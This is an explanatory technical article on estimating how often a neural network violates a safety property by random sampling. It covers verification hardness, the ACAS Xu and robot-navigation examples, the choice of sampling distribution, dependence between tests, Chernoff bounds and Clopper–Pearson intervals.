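# Estimating how often a neural network violates a safety property by random sampling: Chernoff bounds, tolerance limits and rare failures

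## What a violation rate is and why it is estimated by sampling

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers use neural networks to steer robots, warn aircraft of collisions and recognise images, and in some of these uses a wrong output can injure people. A network that does well on all its training examples may still behave badly on an input that nobody tried. Researchers therefore write down a rule the network must not break and try to find its violation rate, which is the share of inputs on which it breaks the rule. Computing this rate exactly takes too long except for very small networks, so researchers usually draw inputs at random, run the network on each and count the violations. They then use statistical theory to turn the count into a bound on the true rate, with a stated chance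 that the bound is wrong.

### Properties and rates

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers by passing them through layers of hidden nodes. Each hidden node computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer. In the networks discussed here, it then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, give an example of a small network with two inputs and one output ("DNN" stands for deep neural network). For the input (1, 0), its two hidden nodes compute the sums 5 and −1, the ReLU turns these into 5 and 0, and the output is −5.

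A safety property is a set of allowed inputs together with the outputs that the network must not produce on them. In the toy example, the allowed inputs are all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, and the forbidden outputs are the negative numbers, so (1, 0) is a violation because the network's output there is negative. The allowed set is usually a box, meaning one interval for each input coordinate. Many papers state the property in negated form, with a "precondition" on the input and a "postcondition" that describes the bad outputs, so an output that satisfies the postcondition violates the safety property.

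A rate also needs a sampling distribution, the probability distribution from which the test inputs come. The violation rate p is the probability that an input drawn from this distribution violates the property:

p = P(f(x) is a forbidden output), where f is the network and x comes from the sampling distribution.

If the distribution is uniform over a box, p is the volume of the violating region divided by the volume of the box. On a grid, p is the number of violating points divided by the total number of points. Marzari and colleagues use a grid with steps of 0.01 over the unit square, which has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. They find that 8,951 of them violate the property, so p is 87.7%. A different distribution over the same square would generally give a different p. Some authors prefer to use the complement, 1−p. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it the safe probability and compute a guaranteed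 range for it in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*.

### What a verifier reports

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a property holds for all allowed inputs at once. In the field's annual competition, a tool earns 10 points for proving that a property holds and 10 for finding a counterexample, an input that breaks it, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It earns nothing for running out of time or returning "unknown", and it loses 150 points for a wrong result. Even a correct proof may not fully apply to the network as it runs on a computer. Many verifiers model exact real arithmetic, while computers round, so the two can give different results for inputs very close to the edge of the violating region. The competition's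 organisers rewrote their rules for checking counterexamples in 2026 partly for this reason.

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype that most later papers reuse. The original design looked up its decisions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The network labelled 2_7, for example, covers the second advisory and the seventh time. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction in which it lies, the intruder's heading, and the speeds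 of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in total and outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The action with the lowest score is the recommended one.

Much of the work on violation rates uses one ACAS Xu property, φ2. Its inputs describe a distant, slow intruder, at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. On these inputs, "clear of conflict" must never get the highest score, which marks the worst action. Katz and colleagues checked φ2 on 36 networks and found counterexamples for 35 of them (the counting paper by Marzari and colleagues gives 34). Katz and colleagues later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. A violation of φ2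 is therefore a breach of a formal requirement, and its rate does not measure how often near-collisions occur.

A counterexample is a single point, so it doesn't show how much of the box around it is also unsafe. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out that two networks can both fail verification even if one has a small violating area around the counterexample and the other has large areas scattered across the box. Their estimates, from a million random inputs per network, suggest that such differences are common. For property φ2, which a verifier reports as violated on both networks, they estimate a violation rate of about 0.15% on network 4_9 and 2.8% on network 5_7.

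### Counting every violation

One remedy is to call the verifier many times. The exact method in the counting paper starts with the whole box and uses the verifier to check whether it contains any violating inputs and whether it contains any non-violating ones. If there are no violating inputs, the box adds nothing to the count. If there are no non-violating inputs, the whole box counts as unsafe. If there are both, the method cuts the box in half and checks each half the same way. Once no mixed boxes remain, p is the total volume of the unsafe boxes divided by the volume of the original box.

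The method takes a lot of computation because it has to keep splitting any box that straddles the boundary between the violating and non-violating regions, down to the resolution of the grid. With two inputs the boundary is a curve, and on a grid with 100 steps per side a slanted line crosses roughly 100 cells. With five inputs the boundary is a four-dimensional surface, which can cross about 100⁴, or a hundred million, cells, and each may need two calls to the verifier.

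Marzari and colleagues ran the exact counter on random networks with two hidden layers of 32 nodes. It took 196, 210 and 234 minutes on the three networks with two inputs, and did not finish within the 24-hour limit on any of the three with five inputs. It also timed out on a network with ten inputs and on the ACAS Xu networks. By contrast, a single yes/no check of φ2 took between 8 and 85 seconds on the five ACAS Xu networks for which they give times.

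The verifier they used probably accounts for part of those three hours, and verifiers have become much faster. Reluplex took about 39 minutes on average to find a counterexample to φ2 in 2017, compared with roughly 8 seconds in the 2023 figures. But a faster verifier shortens each call without reducing the number of calls. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) still lists 6,352 seconds for an exact method on VCAS, a small collision-avoidance task. Approximate methods recovered about 90% of the unsafe region on the same task in 0.3 to 12.8 seconds.

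There is also a theoretical reason to expect exact counting to be slow. Katz and colleagues proved that the verifier's yes/no question is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the evidence is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so a fast method for that problem would give a fast method for all of them. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the corresponding problems of counting how many pieces of evidence exist. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violations is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in #P. No known method solves a #P-complete problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

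Their proof reuses the earlier one. It begins with 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". For each clause, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

where each q is 1 if that part of the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The result is 1 when at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the results, so its output equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them hold. Call that output forbidden, restrict the inputs to 0 and 1, and every satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violation. Anyone who could count the violations could therefore count the satisfying assignments, a problem that Leslie Valiant had shown to be #P-complete in 1979.

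The theorem concerns the worst case, and individual networks can be easy. If a verifier proves the property, then p is 0 and no counting is needed. #P-completeness also doesn't prove that counting takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs exponential time, with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reports in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that such a refutation would give subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT.

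Approximating the count to within a constant factor is still hard, because the approximation would have to distinguish zero violations from one, which is the NP-complete question the verifier has to answer. Random sampling avoids this difficulty by giving a weaker guarantee, that the estimate is within a fixed margin of p with high probability.

### Random inputs as coin tosses

Draw n inputs independently from the sampling distribution, run the network on each, and let k be the number of violations. Each test is then the toss of a biased coin that lands on "violation" with probability p, and k follows the binomial distribution:

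P(k violations) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n tests. On average k is np, which makes k/n the natural estimate of p. The typical error of that estimate, its standard deviation, is √(p(1−p)/n). In the toy example, with p = 87.7% and n = 10, at least eight of the ten inputs violate the property with probability 89%, and all ten do so with probability 27%. A tester who saw ten violations in ten tries and concluded that the network always fails would be wrong.

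The statistical model requires independent draws and a fixed network. If a developer retrains the network on the violations found, the old count applies only to the network before retraining.

The binomial formula depends only on n, k and p, not on the number of inputs or the size of the network. A bigger network makes each test slower but does not increase the number of tests needed for a given accuracy. The second test case, mapless navigation, illustrates this benefit. A robot drives towards a target without a map, using laser distance readings and the distance and direction of the target. The paper on safe regions studies navigation networks with 22 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLU nodes, and five outputs for the robot's possible actions. The property forbids an unsafe action in a dangerous situation, such as when an obstacle is straight ahead.

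Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a property of this kind for a simpler robot with five laser readings. If the front reading is between 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, "forward" must score lower than either turn, wherever the target is.

Exact counting is infeasible for the navigation networks, which have 22 input variables. Sampling a million points took at most 0.6 seconds per network and gave estimated violation rates of 32.4% and 44.1% for two of the three networks. Sampling found no violations in the third, and a verifier confirmed that it had none.

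*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023), a study of navigation networks, compared sampled violation rates with formally computed ones and found an average error of 0.69% with only 100 samples. Estimates from 100 samples are not typically this accurate. If the true violation rate p is one half, the standard deviation of the estimate is 5 percentage points.

Sampling cannot prove that violations are absent. Katz and colleagues objected that the earlier practice of testing the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters could miss faulty behaviour between the tested points.

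### What confidence means

A statistical procedure uses k to compute a bound on the true rate p, such as an upper limit. Because the sample is random, the limit is random too, and an unlucky sample can produce a limit below p. The confidence, 1−δ, is the minimum probability, over repeated random samples, that the procedure gives a true bound. If δ is 0.05, the bound is true at least 95% of the time in the long run, whatever the value of p.

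The network and its violation rate p are fixed, and only the sample is random. Once the sample is drawn, the statement "p is below 1%" is either true or false, so the 95% confidence level is not the probability that the statement is true or that the network is safe.

Suppose a developer tests each network on 300 random inputs and certifies that its violation rate is below 1% if none of them causes a violation. A network whose true rate is 1% or more passes with probability at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the rule has 95% confidence. If the developer tests 1,000 networks that all have a violation rate of 1.1%, about 36 pass and receive false certificates. If the 1,000 networks have no violations, all of them pass and receive true certificates. The rule has the same confidence in both cases because its confidence doesn't depend on how common safe networks are. The probability that a particular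 network is safe does depend on this, and a sample from one network doesn't reveal it. Calculating that probability therefore requires an assumption about how common safe networks are, which Bayesian statisticians call a prior.

A high-confidence interval can still be wide. Marzari and colleagues used a randomised method called CountingProVe to compute nine intervals for a network whose exact violation rate they knew to be 55.22%, three each at 85%, 90% and 99% confidence. One of the 99% intervals runs from 54.13% to 57.5%, and another from 19.39% to 84.35%. All nine contain the true rate, but this is only weak evidence that the stated confidence levels are right. If each interval's chance of containing the true rate were exactly its stated confidence level, nine independent intervals would all contain it 43% of the time. The justification for the confidence levels is therefore the mathematical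 proof behind the method.

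## Choosing which inputs to sample and what to count

A confidence statement about p holds only for the distribution from which the test inputs were sampled. Bounds computed from uniform draws over a box and from a log of a robot's journeys can both be correct, even when the violation rate under one distribution is hundreds of times the rate under the other. The tester therefore has to choose the distribution before doing any statistics, and also has to decide whether to count single decisions or complete runs.

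### Uniform, logged and perturbed inputs

Uniform sampling over a box is the easiest option. It needs no data about how people will use the network, so a tester can do it before the robot's first run. It also tests unusual combinations of inputs that don't appear in any log, and its results are easy to compare with a verifier's because both cover the same box.

The drawback of sampling uniformly from a box is that the violation rate depends on the bounds chosen for each input. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes an indoor robot with 11 laser readings, each between 0 and 3 metres. One of its safety properties forbids driving forward when the three central readings are all 0.2 metres or less. That situation fills (0.2/3)³, or about 0.03%, of the box. The physical robot's laser measures up to 12 metres, but the researchers capped its readings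 at 3. With the full range, the same situation would fill 1/64 as much of the box, and its contribution to the violation rate would shrink by the same factor, even if the robot behaved the same near a wall.

Sampling logged or simulated states makes p reflect actual use. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs a system receives in use its operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines a classifier's failure rate as the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn from this profile. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), by the same group, argues that testing that ignores the profile may waste effort on failures that are unrealistic or very rare in use.

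The profile is hard to obtain. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers usually collect training data so that every category is well represented. Such data may not show how often each category comes up in use. For a robot, the profile also depends on the network under test because, as Marzari and colleagues stress in their survey, a controller's actions affect which states it meets. A log from an older controller therefore records the states that controller reached, and the new one may reach others. A simulator can produce states for the new controller, but they may differ from those in the real world.

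A third option is to start from one input, such as a laser scan with an obstacle straight ahead, and add small random changes. This suits questions about sensor noise. It also helps with images, where every test needs a known correct label. In the image datasets that Zhao and colleagues cite, pictures of different classes lie much further apart than the changes testers usually make, so a slightly altered picture keeps its correct label. But the result applies only to inputs near the starting one. A classifier can also be stable under these changes without being correct, for example if it labels every picture "dog".

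Zhao and colleagues combine local tests with the operational profile. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the failure rate pᵢ in each cell by sampling there, and estimate the probability wᵢ that an input in use falls in that cell. The overall rate is then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ, where m is the number of cells.

If the network stays the same but its use changes, only the cells' weights need updating. The obstacle is the number of cells. The two-input example has 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, and five inputs at the same resolution would need nearly a trillion.

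### A small region that the robot visits often

Suppose the network violates the property everywhere in a region that fills 0.01% of the box, and nowhere else. Suppose also that the robot spends 5% of its time in that region, perhaps because its charging station is in a narrow corner. Under uniform sampling, p is 0.01%. Under the operational profile, the weighted sum is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 5%, which is 500 times as high.

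A test with 1,000 uniform inputs would find no violation with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A thousand decisions in use would contain 50 violations on average. More uniform samples wouldn't fix this. Ten million of them would yield about 1,000 violations and a very accurate estimate of 0.01%, but this robot's violation rate in use is 5%.

A limit on how densely the robot's states cluster also limits how far the violation rate in use can exceed the uniform rate. If the box is scaled to have a volume of 1, the uniform distribution has a density of 1 everywhere. If D is the maximum density of the states the robot visits, the share of time it spends in any region is at most D times the region's volume, so the violation rate in use is at most D times the uniform rate. In the example, if the robot's visits are spread evenly over the unsafe region, the density there is 500, and 500 × 0.01%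 gives the correct 5%.

Corsi and colleagues use this argument for robots whose controller has two parts. A large pretrained model reads images and instructions and condenses them into a short list of numbers. A small network receives that list together with safety readings, such as laser distances, and picks the action. The researchers analyse only the small network. Their method marks part of its input box as certified, which means that, with 99.99% confidence, at least a fraction R = 99.5% of that part is free of violations. Outside the certified part, a program called a shield checks each action while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones. Violations can therefore come only from the uncaught errors inside the certified part. If that part fills a share V of the box, then

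violation rate per decision ≤ (1−R) · D · V.

For the indoor robot, V was 78.9%, so (1−R) · V is about 0.39%. This is the bound if the robot visits all states equally often (D = 1). The bound is 3.9% if D is 10, and it exceeds 100% and is useless once D passes about 250.

D can easily get that high when a network has many inputs. If each of the 11 laser readings stayed within half of its range, D would be at least 2¹¹, or 2,048. In a room with a fixed layout, D is infinite. The robot's position and heading are only three numbers, and they determine all 11 readings, so the visited states lie on a three-dimensional surface, which has no volume in the 11-dimensional box of possible readings. Corsi and colleagues prove the bound but give no value of D for their robots.

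Without a limit on D, a network could satisfy the volume guarantee and still drive forward every time a wall was right in front of it. The guarantee allows violations in up to 0.39% of the box, which is about 13 times the volume of the region where the three central readings are short.

Running these robots gives better evidence. The shielded controllers committed no violations in simulated tests of 100 episodes. The same tests show that volume is a poor predictor of frequency. The indoor robot had a smaller certified share than the outdoor one (78.9% against 82.7%), yet the shield replaced fewer of its actions (0.12% against 0.74%).

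### States that can never occur

Uniform sampling can also make a network look worse than it is, because it counts violations on inputs that no robot will encounter. For example, neighbouring laser rays tend to hit the same wall, so few real rooms would produce a scan whose readings jump at random between 0 and 3 metres.

The problem is severe for recurrent networks, which have a memory, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step the network updates the hidden state from its previous value and the new observation, and the action depends on the result. Only some hidden states can arise from a real sequence of observations, so a tester who draws hidden states uniformly will mostly get states the network can never reach.

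Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, filter out infeasible hidden states with a method called RNN-ProVe. While the controller trains, they record each hidden state and the situation in which it arose. They then train a second network to predict whether a given hidden state is feasible in a given situation. They draw hidden states uniformly, discard those that this network classifies as infeasible, and compute the violation rate on the rest.

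They tested the method on grid worlds in which a robot sees only the neighbouring cells and must cross to the opposite corner. Obstacles fill about a fifth of the cells, and a violation is an action that leads to a collision. For comparison, they ran a much slower method that computes the violating volume without sampling.

| Grid | Rate without filter | Rate with filter | Kept out of 1 million | Slower method |
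|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 127,359 | 1.44% |
| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 110,293 | 13.01% |
| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% | 127,015 | no result in 45 minutes |

Naive sampling overstated the rate about 17-fold on the smallest grid but only 1.6-fold on the middle one, so no fixed factor would correct it. The 4 × 4 result is the best check on the filter because the slower method used an exact feasibility test on that grid. On the 8 × 8 grid, the slower method relied on the same learned classifier, so the close agreement is little evidence that the classifier is right.

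On the largest grid, the stated error margin is 2.61 percentage points at 99% confidence. That is more than three times the estimate, so the guarantee is consistent with any rate from 0 to 3.4%. The guarantee also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on uniform draws as on the held-out examples used to test it. The classifier may wrongly reject a hidden state that arises in use but never arose in training.

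The result still isn't a frequency after filtering, because every hidden state that passes the filter gets the same weight, whether the robot reaches it on every journey or almost never.

### Violations per decision and failures per rollout

States recorded while the controller runs are necessarily feasible, at least in the simulator or building where it ran. They are grouped into rollouts, each of which is one complete run of the controller, such as a trip from start to target. The tester can count either the decisions that violate the property or the rollouts that go wrong, and the two rates can be very different.

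Let p be the violation rate per decision on the states that rollouts visit, and let T be the number of decisions in a rollout. If the decisions are independent, each avoids a violation with probability 1−p, and all T avoid one with probability (1−p)ᵀ. The probability of at least one violation in the rollout is therefore

1 − (1−p)ᵀ.

With p = 0.1% and T = 500, this is 39%.

Decisions in a rollout are rarely independent, because each action affects the next state. Even then, the average number of violations per rollout is Tp, and by the union bound the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed Tp. In the example, at most 50% of rollouts contain a violation. The true figure could be as low as 0.1%, if one rollout in a thousand violates the property at every step and the others never do. To guarantee with this bound that at most 1% of rollouts contain a violation, a tester would have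 to show that p is at most 0.002%.

Both formulas can greatly overestimate the risk. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) compared them with simulated collision rates for robots following a planned path past obstacles. On one problem, the true probability of a collision was 1.01% on average, but combining the collision probabilities at separate points along the path gave 22.67% with the union bound and 20.35% with the independence formula. A robot that drifts towards an obstacle is in danger at several neighbouring points, and both formulas treat these as separate risks. Checking more points increases the error, because the union bound grows without limit and the independence formula approaches 100%. The independence formula can also underestimate the risk if a violation at one step makes violations at other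 steps less likely, whereas the union bound never underestimates it, even when events are dependent.

A violation also does not always lead to a collision. The indoor robot in the study by Corsi and colleagues breaks a rule if it drives forward with a wall 0.2 metres ahead, but one step moves it at most about 0.063 metres, so it can still turn away. The robot can also collide without breaking a rule, because each of its five rules applies only when at least two neighbouring laser readings are short, and a thin pole that only one ray hits triggers none of them.

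In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) report both per-state and per-episode rates for seven controllers in a simulated arena with eight obstacles. For every state in the recorded runs, they computed the range of actions the network could output if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. They then simulated nine actions from that range for one short interval and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision. For a controller trained with TD3, a standard learning algorithm, 98.4% of states passed this test, but 15% of episodes ended in a collision.

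Their computing times imply about 90 states per run. With 1.6% of states failing, the independence formula predicts at least one failed state in 77% of runs, so most failed checks probably did not lead to a crash. The failure rate per state also doesn't correctly rank the controllers by how often they collide. A controller trained with another method, RCPO, had fewer safe states (97.4%) than the TD3 controller but collided in only 4% of episodes. He and colleagues say that checking single states does not prove safety over a whole run.

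### What independent samples require

The binomial formula assumes that every test comes from the same distribution and that the result of one test does not change the probabilities for another. Uniform draws from a random number generator satisfy these assumptions, but successive frames from one rollout do not. For example, a robot that faces a wall for ten seconds, with ten laser scans per second, produces a hundred nearly identical inputs. If the network errs on one of them, it probably errs on most.

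In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain that failures cluster when the inputs follow a path that enters a failure region and stays there for a while. For example, a sudden change in driving conditions can make a self-driving vehicle commit a series of mistakes in a row. They consider independence reasonable when the software rarely has to act and both the system and its surroundings reset between those occasions.

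Their companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), uses a simple model of clustering that shows how much it matters. Let r be the probability that a violation is followed immediately by another. The probability that n successive tests are all clean is then

(1−p) · (1 − (1−r)p/(1−p))ⁿ⁻¹.

If r equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1−p)ⁿ. If r is 1, the formula gives 1−p for every n, so clean tests after the first add no information.

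The developer in the earlier example certifies a violation rate below 1% after 300 clean tests. If the tests are independent, a network with p = 1% passes 4.9% of the time. If r is 0.9, so that violations come in runs of ten on average, it passes 73% of the time. The rule is meant to give 95% confidence, but in this case it gives at most 27%.

Statisticians can correct for dependence if they know how strong it is. Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, gives a new proof of a known Chernoff-type bound for Markov chains, which are random sequences whose next state depends only on the current one. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how slowly the chain forgets its current state, with λ = 0 for independent samples. The bound for n dependent samples is the same as the usual bound for

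n · (1−λ)/(1+λ)

independent ones. For a chain that repeats its current state with probability 0.99 and otherwise draws a fresh one, λ is 0.99, and a million frames count as about 5,000. To use the result, a tester needs a proven upper limit on λ, which is hard to get for a robot in varied surroundings.

Counting each rollout as one sample is usually simpler. The tester keeps the controller fixed, draws a new starting state and new random noise for every rollout, and records only whether the rollout failed. The rollouts are then independent of each other even if the decisions within each one are not, but a thousand rollouts of 500 decisions give n = 1,000, not 500,000. A tester who wants the failure rate per decision can keep one randomly chosen decision from each rollout, if all rollouts have the same length.

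A million frames drawn independently at random from a log of 20 journeys give a valid bound on the violation rate within that log. For estimating the rate on future journeys, however, the sample size is still only 20.

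## Estimating the rate with Chernoff bounds

A Chernoff bound is an upper limit on the chance that a sample average lies far from its true mean, and this limit shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. A tester can use it to calculate how far the estimate k/n may be from p, and how many tests a given accuracy requires. Herman Chernoff described the method in 1952, and it now has several versions, some named after other people.

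### Deriving the bound

The derivation starts from Markov's inequality, by which P(Y ≥ a) is at most the mean of Y divided by a, for any nonnegative quantity Y and any a > 0. If Y reached a more often, those cases alone would push the mean above its true value. Applied directly to the count k, the inequality is weak, because it only limits the probability that k reaches twice its mean to at most one half, however large n is.

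The standard proof, one of five that Mulzer (2018) gives in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of the count instead. For any s > 0, the count reaches (p+ε)n exactly when eˢᵏ reaches e^(s(p+ε)n), so

P(k ≥ (p+ε)n) ≤ E[eˢᵏ] / e^(s(p+ε)n),

where E means the average over random samples.

The next step uses independence. The count is a sum of n results, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so eˢᵏ is a product of n factors. The mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, and each factor has mean 1 − p + peˢ. This gives

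P(k ≥ (p+ε)n) ≤ [(1 − p + peˢ) / e^(s(p+ε))]ⁿ.

The inequality holds for every positive s, so one may pick the s that makes the right-hand side smallest. Calculus gives eˢ = (1−p)(p+ε) / (p(1−p−ε)), and substituting this value yields

P(k/n ≥ p+ε) ≤ e^(−n·D(p+ε‖p)), with D(a‖p) = a ln(a/p) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−p)).

D(a‖p) is the relative entropy, which measures how far apart the probabilities a and p are. It is 0 when a = p and grows as a moves away from p. Since n multiplies D in the exponent, doubling the sample size squares the bound, so a bound of 2% becomes 0.04%. Counting non-violations instead of violations gives the matching bound for estimates that are too low, with D(p−ε‖p) in the exponent.

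Kuszmaul (2025), in *A Simple and Combinatorial Approach to Proving Chernoff Bounds and Their Generalizations*, derives such bounds together with lower bounds that match them up to constant factors in the exponent, so the exponential decline is real and not an artifact of this particular proof. Mulzer shows that the Chernoff bound also holds slightly beyond the coin-tossing model, for tests with different violation probabilities, if p stands for their average, and for draws without replacement from a finite set, such as a log of recorded states.

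### Additive and multiplicative forms

The relative-entropy form is awkward to solve for n or ε, so most papers use one of two simpler versions. The second derivative of D(a‖p) with respect to a is 1/(a(1−a)), which is never less than 4. Integrating twice from a = p gives D(p+ε‖p) ≥ 2ε², and hence the additive form:

P(k/n ≥ p+ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Most authors call this Hoeffding's bound, though Okamoto proved it for counts in 1959. The multiplicative form measures the error as a fraction γ of the true rate:

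P(k ≥ (1+γ)np) ≤ (e^γ / (1+γ)^(1+γ))^(np).

Both bounds come from loosening the relative-entropy form, so neither can be tighter than it. The table compares them with the exact binomial probability for two networks, each tested on 1,000 inputs.

| | p = 1%, at least 20 violations | p = 50%, at least 550 violations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.33% | 0.09% |
| Relative entropy | 2.0% | 0.67% |
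| Multiplicative | 2.1% | 8.9% |
| Additive | 82% | 0.67% |

The additive form does not contain p, so it must hold even at p = 1/2, where k/n varies most. This makes it loose when p is close to 0 or 1, where k/n varies much less. For small deviations, the multiplicative form is tighter than the additive form when p is below about one quarter and looser when p is above that. Most networks considered for deployment have violation rates far below one quarter.

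### From a bound to a sample size

A two-sided estimate can fail by being too high or too low. Adding the two additive bounds gives a failure probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²), and this is no more than δ when

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, n is 26,492. A margin of a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many tests, about 2.65 million. Raising the confidence adds far fewer tests than narrowing the margin does. Going from 99% to 99.99% confidence at a margin of one point less than doubles the sample.

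The formula is popular because it requires no knowledge of p, but for the same reason its margin is not very informative when p is far below ε. An estimate of 0.02% with a margin of one percentage point is compatible with a rate of 1%, fifty times as high. This problem can remain even with a million samples, which give a margin of 0.16 percentage points at 99% confidence. Marzari and colleagues used a sample of that size to estimate a rate of about 0.15% for the collision-avoidance network 4_9. The additive interval therefore runs from 0 to about 0.31%, although the sample contained roughly 1,500 violations. An exact calculation from the same count gives an interval of about 0.14% to 0.16%.

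A tester who cares about small rates may prefer a relative margin, such as "within 10% of p". A two-sided multiplicative bound in Mulzer's survey has failure probability at most 2e^(−γ²np/4) for γ up to 1, which leads to

n ≥ 4 ln(2/δ) / (γ²p).

For γ = 10% and 99% confidence, the bound requires about 2,119/p tests. That is about 212,000 tests for a violation rate of 1%, 21 million for 0.01%, and 2.1 billion for one in a million. The expected number of violations, np, is about 2,119 in all three cases. The constant is larger than necessary (a normal approximation suggests that about 660 violations would be enough), but reducing it would not remove the factor of 1/p. This is because relative accuracy depends on the number of violations observed, and each one takes 1/p tests on average.

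### The exact interval for a finished test

Once the test is over and k is known, a computer can add up the binomial probabilities, so the Clopper–Pearson interval uses them directly instead of a bound. At 95% confidence, its upper end is the rate at which a sample would contain k or fewer violations 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which a sample would contain k or more 2.5% of the time. The true p falls above the interval only if the count is among the lowest 2.5% for that p, and below it only if the count is among the highest 2.5%, so the interval misses p with probability at most 5%.

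Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give a formula that any statistics package can evaluate:

lower end = B(δ/2; k, n−k+1), upper end = B(1−δ/2; k+1, n−k),

where B(q; a, b) is the point below which a Beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q. (The case k = 0 has a simpler formula, which the next section derives.)

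Take 10 violations in 1,000 tests. The three methods give these 95% intervals for p:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Additive bound | 0 to 5.29% |
| Relative-entropy bound, solved numerically | 0.37% to 2.11% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.48% to 1.83% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval is about a quarter narrower than the relative-entropy one and requires the same assumptions. It also lets testers plan for fewer samples. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues find that it needs 9,701 samples in the worst case, against 18,445 for the additive bound. They advise against using the additive bound to estimate probabilities. That advice seems right for reporting a finished test, but the Chernoff forms remain useful in proofs and for seeing how n depends on p, ε and δ.

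The textbook interval, k/n plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard deviations, is a worse choice. It relies on a normal approximation, and for many values of p it contains p less than 95% of the time. When the sample contains no violations, the interval shrinks to the single point 0.

Clopper–Pearson errs in the other direction. Only n+1 counts are possible, so the procedure can't match its stated confidence exactly at every p. Voráček (2024) gives an extreme example in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. With two tests and 95% confidence, the highest lower limit the one-sided version can produce is 22.4%, so for a network with p = 50% the limit is correct every time. Voráček makes the confidence exactly 95% by using a random number in the calculation. As a result, two testers with identical counts can report different limits, which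 may be hard to explain to a regulator.

### Stopping when the result looks good

All the bounds so far assume that the tester fixed n in advance. Suppose instead that a developer wants to certify p < 1% at 95% confidence and starts with the rule from the first section, 300 tests without a violation. If one violation occurs, the developer continues to 473 tests, because one violation in 473 would also put the exact upper limit below 1%. After a second violation the developer continues to 628 tests, and after a third to 773.

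Each of these rules is valid only if it is chosen beforehand and used alone, not in succession with the others. A network with p exactly 1% passes the first check 4.9% of the time. The next three checks give it more chances to pass, adding 2.6, 1.8 and 1.4 percentage points. By the fourth check, the false-pass probability is 10.7%, more than twice the permitted 5%.

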